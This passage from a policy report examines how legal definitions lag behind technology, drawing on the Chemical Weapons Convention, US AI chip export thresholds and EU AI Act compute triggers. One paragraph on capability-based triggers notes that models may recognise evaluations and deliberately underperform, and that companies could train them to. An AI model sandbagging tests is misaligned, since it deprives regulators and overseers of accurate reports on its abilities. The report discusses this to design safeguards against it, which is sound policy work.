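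Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention voted in November 2019 to add several groups of Novichok agents to the treaty's lists of chemicals, and the change took effect the following June. Two months later, the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny fell ill from a nerve agent. The OPCW, which oversees the convention, found that the agent resembled the newly listed Novichoks but was not itself on the list. Chemists can alter a molecule faster than governments can update a list. A definition based only on the lists would have missed both this agent and the Novichok used in Salisbury, England, in 2018, before any Novichoks were listed.

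The broad definition in the Chemical Weapons Convention was easier to accept than a similar one would be for many other weapons. The Soviet Union and the United States had already agreed in 1990 to destroy most of their chemical weapons, and the convention's permitted purposes protected the chemical industry. The definition covers many substances, but the convention forbids only one kind of use, which most governments were ready to give up.

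### Checking what a chemical is for

The disadvantage of a purpose test is that inspectors can't measure intentions. Suppose a laboratory holds 50 grams of a nerve agent and says it uses them to test gas masks. The purpose is permitted and the amount is plausible, yet a tiny fraction of it could kill someone. If the laboratory held 500 kilograms, the quantity alone would make its explanation hard to believe. The reference to "types and quantities" therefore helps inspectors identify an arsenal, but it is much less useful for identifying a small amount kept for murder.

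Routine inspections depend on the lists, so they were also of little use against an unlisted agent. In September 2017 the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed its entire declared stockpile, nearly 40,000 tonnes. The Salisbury attack came less than six months later. Russia had to declare any chemical weapon, listed or not, but inspectors could confirm only that it had destroyed what it declared.

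The convention allows a member to demand a short-notice inspection of almost any site in another member's territory, but no member requested one in the convention's first 25 years. A government that did so would have risked embarrassment if inspectors found nothing, and might have prompted a similar demand in return.

Members have also disputed which purposes the convention permits. Because of the purpose test, much of the argument shifted to these exceptions and away from the list of substances. The convention allows toxic chemicals for law enforcement, including riot control. In 2002 Russian forces pumped a powerful anaesthetic into a Moscow theatre where militants were holding hundreds of hostages, and more than 120 hostages died. Members did not decide until 2021 that spraying chemicals that act on the central nervous system is inconsistent with law enforcement.

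### Chips built to fit the rules

US controls on AI chips began with a numerical test. In October 2022 the Commerce Department required a licence to export a chip to China if its performance score was at least 4,800 and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The score was the chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its score is 312 × 16 = 4,992.

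The A100 met both conditions. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which had the same score but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes per second. It then made the H800, a similarly reduced version of its newer H100. Because the rule joined its two conditions with "and", Nvidia had to reduce only one number, and it chose the data transfer speed, which left the processing power intact. DeepSeek later reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800 chips.

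In October 2023 the department dropped the condition on data exchange and added lower thresholds that depended partly on a chip's performance per square millimetre, to prevent companies from getting around the controls by combining many small chips. For a chip as large as the H20, Nvidia's next product for China, the controls began at a score of 2,400, and the H20 scored 2,368.

| Chip | Score | Data exchange (GB per second) | Under the 2022 test | Under the 2023 test |
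|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Controlled | Controlled |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | Outside | Controlled |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | Controlled | Controlled |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | Outside | Controlled |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | Outside | Outside |

The 2023 redefinition also changed what kind of chip Chinese companies could buy. The H800 had all of the H100's processing power, while the H20 had about 15 percent of it. But the H20 could read its memory faster than the H100, which makes it useful for running a model after training. The new definition measured what mattered most for training and did not adequately account for the growing importance of the computation used to run trained models.

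The department made this correction in a year, compared with eight years for cruisers and 19 for warheads. It did not need the agreement of other governments or a vote in Congress. The same freedom lets an administration relax the controls. In April 2025 the Trump administration required a licence for the H20, but it reversed that decision in the summer. In December President Trump said he would allow sales to China of the H200, which has about the same score as the H100. The H200 was still within the definition, but the government can license sales of any chip the definition covers.

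### Renting a chip instead of buying it

A Chinese company can also use a controlled chip without importing it, by renting time in a data centre in another country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announces a rule intended to stop companies from avoiding the controls this way. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026.

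A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that controlled chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or certain other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold for "significant" at a combined score of 12 million. About 758 H100 chips would reach it. At 40 percent of full speed in 16-bit arithmetic, they would perform about 2.3 × 10^24 operations in 90 days, somewhat less than DeepSeek used for V3. It would take them more than a year to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25.

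The rule counts linked data centres together. If an operator provides 500 H100 chips to Chinese customers at each of two linked sites, the total score is about 15.8 million and the rule applies. If the sites belong to unconnected operators, each scores 7.9 million and neither needs a licence. A customer could therefore avoid the rule by splitting its business among several operators. This would be awkward for one large training run, in which the chips must constantly exchange data, but much easier for answering millions of separate questions.

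The department has extended the controls to more places as well as more uses. Exporters now need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because someone might divert them. Qualifying customers with US headquarters are exempt. The rule also covers a data centre that bought its chips for another purpose and later rents them to Chinese companies. The 2022 test depended mainly on the chip and its destination, whereas the new one also depends on who owns the customer and what the data centre does. The new test is harder for a chip designer to avoid, but it requires exporters to investigate their customers' customers.

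### Weapons that can be counted and software that can be copied

The history of chip controls applies most directly to AI laws because it concerns the same technology. But chips are physical objects that a few companies make and officials can count, while a trained model's weights are data. The weights of Llama 3.1 405B take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. A developer that had published a model could not show that it had destroyed every copy, as Peru could with its cluster munitions.

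A US rule from January 2025 would also have required licences to export the unpublished weights of some of the most powerful models, but the government never enforced it. The November 2026 rule formally removed that control and extended the controls on chips. Export officials now rely on controlling chips, which they can count, but this does little about models that people have already trained and released.

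Software is also easier to change than a weapon. Japan needed shipyards to put larger guns on its *Mogami* cruisers, and other navies could learn of such work. Changing the bank chatbot in the earlier example took one ten-thousandth of the original training compute, and nobody outside the company would have seen the change. A limit based on a model's technical features may therefore lose coverage much faster than the naval limits did. The same applies to a limit on autonomous weapons whose operating mode depends on a software update.

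Chemicals are a closer comparison to AI than ships are, because the same substance can have peaceful and harmful uses and chemists can make variants. But the quantity of a chemical gives an inspector some evidence of its purpose, since testing gas masks doesn't require 500 kilograms of nerve agent. Quantity doesn't provide that evidence for a model that finds flaws in software, because a hospital repairing its computers and a criminal breaking into them can use the same weights, and each needs only one copy.

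## Ways to widen or correct a definition later

The US government had to rewrite its definition of a controlled chip after a year, and a definition of a dangerous AI model may go out of date just as quickly. A legislature can prepare for this when it passes the law by letting an agency update the definition, regulating companies instead of models, testing what models can do, forbidding evasion, or applying light rules to many models and strict rules to a few. Each option loses the sponsor some support.

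### Changing the EU's threshold

The European Commission can change the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOPs through a delegated act, a measure that changes details of a law under authority from the lawmakers. The Commission says it can use this power to update the threshold as algorithms improve and hardware becomes more efficient, and to add benchmarks. The change takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within three months, a period either can extend by another three.

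Updating the law by delegated act is much easier than passing the original law. In 2023 France, Germany and Italy needed only one more government to block the AI Act in the Council. To block a delegated act there, they would need at least a dozen more, because an objection requires a qualified majority.

So far the Commission's advisers have mostly wanted a higher threshold, which would narrow the definition. In *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study for the Commission's research centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) recommended a threshold of 10^26 FLOPs and a review twice a year. They wanted regulators to concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2506230035*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, proposes the same threshold. Among the models Epoch AI was tracking in May 2026, raising the threshold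 to 10^26 would have cut the number above it from about eighteen to three, although both counts are probably too low.

Erben and colleagues note that regulators who want to examine the newest models should raise the threshold as those models grow, while those who want to cover every model with a certain level of ability should lower it as training becomes more efficient. By the estimates cited earlier, the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every six to eight months. Matching a December 2023 model trained with 10^25 FLOPs would then take 1.6 to 4.4 × 10^23 FLOPs three years later, less than a two-hundredth of the 10^26 threshold that the study recommends. The Commission leans towards the first aim, since it says in its guidelines that "high-impact capabilities" do not refer to a fixed level.

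The study also suggests tying the threshold to the largest known training run, for example at a tenth of its compute. If the largest run used 6 × 10^26 FLOPs, the threshold would be 6 × 10^25. Officials would then not have to agree on each new number. But if someone completed a run ten times larger, the threshold would rise to 6 × 10^26, and the extra duties would immediately stop applying to every model between the old and new thresholds, even though those models were no safer than before.

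In February 2026 the Commission made reviewing the compute threshold a priority for the year and postponed work on the criteria for systemic risk, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one by April, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026). There is no sign that it had changed the threshold by early December.

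### Designating a single model

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. Annex XIII to the act lists the criteria, which include the model's size, training data and compute, the kinds of input and output it handles, its autonomy, the tools it can use, and how many people and businesses use it. The Commission has to weigh these together, according to a recital in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, so a model does not have to meet all of them.

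The Commission can start the designation process itself or in response to a "qualified alert" from a panel of independent scientists. ERA Portal Austria's *Commission sets up expert bodies to strengthen AI Act enforcement* (2026) reports that the Commission had appointed the panel's 60 members by June 2026. That was ten months after the duties for these models began. Under rules published on EUR-Lex, at least a simple majority of the panel must support an alert. The provider's extra duties start when the Commission informs it of the designation. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months, but it must give new reasons.

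The Commission could designate the distilled "student" model from the earlier example, which used about a third of the threshold compute. But it would first have to notice the model and gather evidence about it, probably after its release. By contrast, a provider that can foresee its model crossing the threshold has to notify the Commission before training.

There is no reliable evidence that the Commission had designated any model below the threshold by early December 2026. A designation should eventually become public, because the European Commission's *Article 52* requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets.

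The Commission may lack the staff to designate many models. Its evaluation unit has 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). If each designation took four of them three months, the whole unit, doing nothing else, could complete 36 a year. That might be enough for the most prominent models, but not for the many fine-tuned versions that companies and hobbyists release. The AI Office is also new to enforcement. It sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler).

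Fernandez Llorca, Noroozian and Gomez (2025) propose a trigger based on how widely a model is used. Providers above a certain size would report usage figures, and the Commission would look more closely at widely used models. This would help the Commission find popular models that needed little compute. The trigger would work less well for open-weight models, because a developer cannot count the people who run copies on their own computers. It would also miss a model that only one criminal group uses.

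### Legislatures that keep the power

California's legislature kept control of the definitions in SB 53, so any change proposed in the state's yearly review needs a new bill and the governor's signature. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) warns that the thresholds may not keep pace with new training techniques. Opponents can fight every change in public, which makes the original law easier for them to accept.

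American courts have also made delegation riskier. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* notes that courts no longer defer to agencies and that, under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear permission from Congress to decide matters of great economic or political importance. A federal law would therefore be safer if it expressly allowed an agency to change the threshold and limited how far the agency could change it.

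The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, expects definitions of frontier models to diverge as authorities update them. It wants Congress to direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that tests AI models, to develop a definition that is based on capabilities and can change over time. Companies would have a say in the definition, which might make the plan easier to pass but would also give them influence over which of their models were covered.

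### Regulating developers instead of models

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes that the law define the developer. Its sample text covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The duties could range from disclosure to inspections as strict as those for nuclear power plants.

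One argument for regulating large developers instead of individual models is that companies change more slowly than models. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small reasoning model that beat many larger ones at coding and mathematics. It almost certainly fell below SB 1047's compute threshold. A rule for large developers would have covered it without an update, because OpenAI made it.

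Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that some dangers do not come from any single model. A thief might steal an algorithm that makes training far more efficient, an employee might sabotage a company's safety systems, or a company might run dozens of small models together, each below the threshold. They compare AI developers with banks, where one failure in a firm's procedures can make a safe product dangerous overnight. Drugs are different, because what a manufacturer does after a pill leaves the factory rarely makes that pill riskier.

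A law would not have to specify when an updated model becomes a new one if companies reported at regular intervals on any major new capabilities they had found in all their models. A company could also report between those dates if it made an especially risky decision.

The sample text still depends partly on a definition of AI, because it counts only research aimed at models that can perform "a wide range of intellectual tasks" at or above a typical human level. A drug company could spend $2 billion on DNA models without being covered. An accountant would also have to decide how much of a shared data centre's cost counts as AI research.

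A company might try to split its spending among subsidiaries so that none passes $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat companies under common control as one, and that evasion would be obvious among so few developers. This is convincing, and SB 53 already counts affiliates' revenue.

They offer less on small companies. If computing costs fall in line with the efficiency estimates above, an ability that first took $500 million of computing would take $50 million about two years later, which a firm far below the spending threshold could afford. Leaked models raise the same difficulty, because the rule could require a large developer to guard its weights but would not cover people running stolen copies. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that dangerous abilities may spread this way and admit that they have no "very good answer" for systems behind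 the frontier. They suggest investing heavily in defending critical infrastructure and think the leading companies would still need rules of their own.

The laws in California, New York and Illinois are a compromise between the two approaches, because they combine a compute threshold with a revenue threshold and some of their duties concern the company's procedures as a whole. Ball and Ramakrishnan call this kind of mixed design a sensible intermediate step. An article in Lawfare goes further and proposes an industry body whose rules would bind all frontier developers under a federal agency's supervision. The US executive branch is considering such a body. Congress or the agency would still have to define a frontier developer, but the body could change its members' duties without a new law.

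A rule that covers only large developers gives few companies a reason to object, since Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten frontier developers in the United States. But those companies can afford a lot of lobbying, and they may demand that the law cover their smaller rivals too.

### Triggers based on tested capability

A law could instead apply to any model that performs well enough on certain tests. Hobbhahn, Hovy and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, designed such a trigger for the EU. They combine a model's benchmark scores into one number, with each test's weight set by a statistical method. The regulator would choose a reference model, whose score would help set the threshold. Experts would oversee the choice of tests, and the regulator would update the method every six months.

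Suppose a coding test has a weight of 0.6 and a biology test 0.4. A reference model with scores of 70 and 50 gets 62 overall. A distilled model with scores of 75 and 45 gets 63, so the rule covers it, however little computation its training took. A specialised model with scores of 20 and 95 gets 50, so the rule does not cover it, although it is far better at biology than the reference model. A regulator worried about biological weapons would need a separate threshold for the biology test.

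The act's text already includes a trigger of this kind, because the legal test is "high-impact capabilities" and compute only creates a presumption that a model has them. But the Commission's 2025 guidelines left the official benchmarks to future delegated acts, so providers have relied on the compute threshold. Governments can agree that a law should cover the most capable models but disagree about which tests to use. Choosing the reference model is then the hard part, since it may decide whether a particular company has to comply.

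Test scores also come too late to trigger precautions at the start of training, such as protecting the weights against theft, because a regulator can test a model only after much of its training is done. The proposal to use perplexity has the same weakness. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that dangerous abilities may emerge during training, when they are hardest to measure, and that developers who face new duties if they find such abilities have a reason not to look for them.

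Forecasts could partly solve the timing problem by giving regulators time to prepare. At a meeting on the EU's code of practice, the Commission discussed asking providers to estimate when a future system might exceed the highest risk tier their models had reached, according to Digital Watch's *EU advances GPAI framework with focus on forecasting systemic risks*. But a forecast based on OpenAI's pretraining before 2026 would have been badly wrong within months.

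Models may also recognise that they are being tested, and their written reasoning sometimes mentions this suspicion. A model that suspects a test does not necessarily underperform on purpose, but if it did, its score could fall below the threshold. A company could also train a model to do badly on the official tests, so Hobbhahn and colleagues include measures against deliberate underperformance.

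Compute figures can help check the scores. Erben and colleagues recommend investigating models that perform unusually well for their reported compute, because the developer may have underreported it. A regulator could also investigate models that perform unusually badly, in case their scores were deliberately lowered. The two measures are harder to manipulate together than separately.

### A clause against evasion

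An anti-evasion clause is more modest than the Chemical Weapons Convention's catch-all definition. It keeps the existing threshold and adds models that developers could otherwise use to get around it. A law with a threshold of 10^25 FLOPs might include this one:

> A general-purpose model trained with more than 10^23 FLOPs is also covered if more than a tenth of its training data came from a covered model, or if two or more companies trained it under a common plan and together used more than 10^25 FLOPs.

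In the earlier distillation example, the teacher generated 2 trillion of the student's 10 trillion training tokens, so the clause covers the student if the law covers the teacher. The minimum of 10^23 FLOPs excludes a tiny email-sorting model that a shop trains on a chatbot's answers.

The developer could get around the clause by using only the teacher's most useful 0.9 trillion tokens. Another developer might break the rule by accident, because the web contains a lot of unlabelled AI-written text. The drafter could limit the clause to data that a developer knowingly took from a covered model, but the regulator would then have to prove what the developer knew.

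The EU's guidelines already cover some distilled models. If a provider distils its own model, the Commission treats the result as part of the original model's lifecycle. Technology's Legal Edge's *European commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) concludes that smaller variants remain general-purpose models if the larger ones qualified. The guidelines say that other considerations apply when a different company distils the model. A rival that pays for access to a chatbot and trains a new model on its answers may not count as modifying the original.

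The clause covers a model whose training was split between companies if they planned the split together. In the earlier example, one company's further training brought another company's model to 1.05 × 10^25 FLOPs. The clause would not cover that model if the company that did the further training had simply downloaded published weights, because there would have been no common plan.

The drafter could drop the words "under a common plan" and count all the computation behind a model, whoever did it. This would cover both cases, but a small group that fine-tuned a model just below the computation threshold could face the same duties as a leading developer. SB 53 counts the computation used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, as Orrick explains, but its revenue threshold exempts small groups from the main duties.

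Some laws ban evasion in general terms. In the United States, banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and it is a crime to split up a deposit to avoid the report. Such a ban works when the only plausible reason for splitting the deposit is to escape the rule. A similar ban in AI rules would do little about efficient training, which every developer wants anyway. A company that matched last year's best model with a tenth of the compute could say, usually truthfully, that it was trying to save money.

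Adding anti-evasion clauses should reduce support for a law relatively little, because companies that accept the threshold find it awkward to argue for being allowed to evade it. They will still object to vague wording, since a company needs to know in advance whether an ordinary partnership would bring it under the law.

### Light duties for most, heavy duties for few

A legislature could avoid some later corrections by starting with a wide definition and applying the heavy duties to only a small group of the systems it covers. The city from the earlier examples could require a one-page notice for all forty of its programs and an annual audit only for those that influence who receives benefits. If the benefits office moved its fraud scorer into a spreadsheet, the city would already have a notice for the spreadsheet, and the audit would still apply.

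The EU AI Act and California's SB 53 both have a lighter and a stricter tier of duties. The EU's lighter duties, listed in the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, reveal little about whether a model could help someone build a weapon. California's include incident reports, which are more useful to a regulator deciding who belongs in the stricter tier. A good lighter tier would also require developers to report total compute, user numbers and the results of any tests for dangerous abilities.

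The formula from earlier in the report can be used to estimate roughly how much support a sponsor could lose by adding a light tier and still improve the score. The narrow rule had 50 percent coverage, full depth and a 70 percent chance of adoption, for a score of 0.35. Suppose the sponsor adds a light tier that covers another 40 percent of the harm at a depth of 0.2. The score becomes P × (0.5 + 0.4 × 0.2), or 0.58 × P, where P is the new chance of adoption. This is higher than 0.35 as long as P stays above about 60 percent, so the light tier improves the score if it lowers the chance of adoption by less than about 10 percentage points.

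This calculation leaves out what the regulator learns from the light tier and the possibility of moving a model into the stricter one later. Opponents will consider that possibility. A start-up that could easily file a one-page notice may still fight the bill because it expects an audit requirement to follow.

### Opponents who want the definition fixed

Companies outside a narrow definition have a strong interest in keeping it narrow. Suppose a company would lose $10 million if a law covered it. A narrow bill that an agency has a 50 percent chance of widening would cost it $5 million on average, and one that nobody can widen would cost it nothing. If a sponsor narrows a bill to win this company's support, adding an easy way to widen it again may halve what the change is worth to the company. When Wiener narrowed SB 53 to meet opponents' concerns, he also removed the Attorney General's power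 to update a definition.

Limits on an agency's power to update a definition can make that power easier to accept. A law could let the agency move a threshold only between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOPs, so that a company whose models are well below that range would know the agency could not extend the rule to them. The agency could then adjust to gradual changes in training, but it could do nothing about a dangerous model trained with 10^24 FLOPs.

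A legislature could also make the whole law expire after a few years, which would force everyone to negotiate again. Opponents might then wait for it to lapse, unless they expected something worse to replace it. The federal draft that would suspend some state AI laws for three years could give companies a reason to negotiate, because they would face the state laws again if Congress did nothing.
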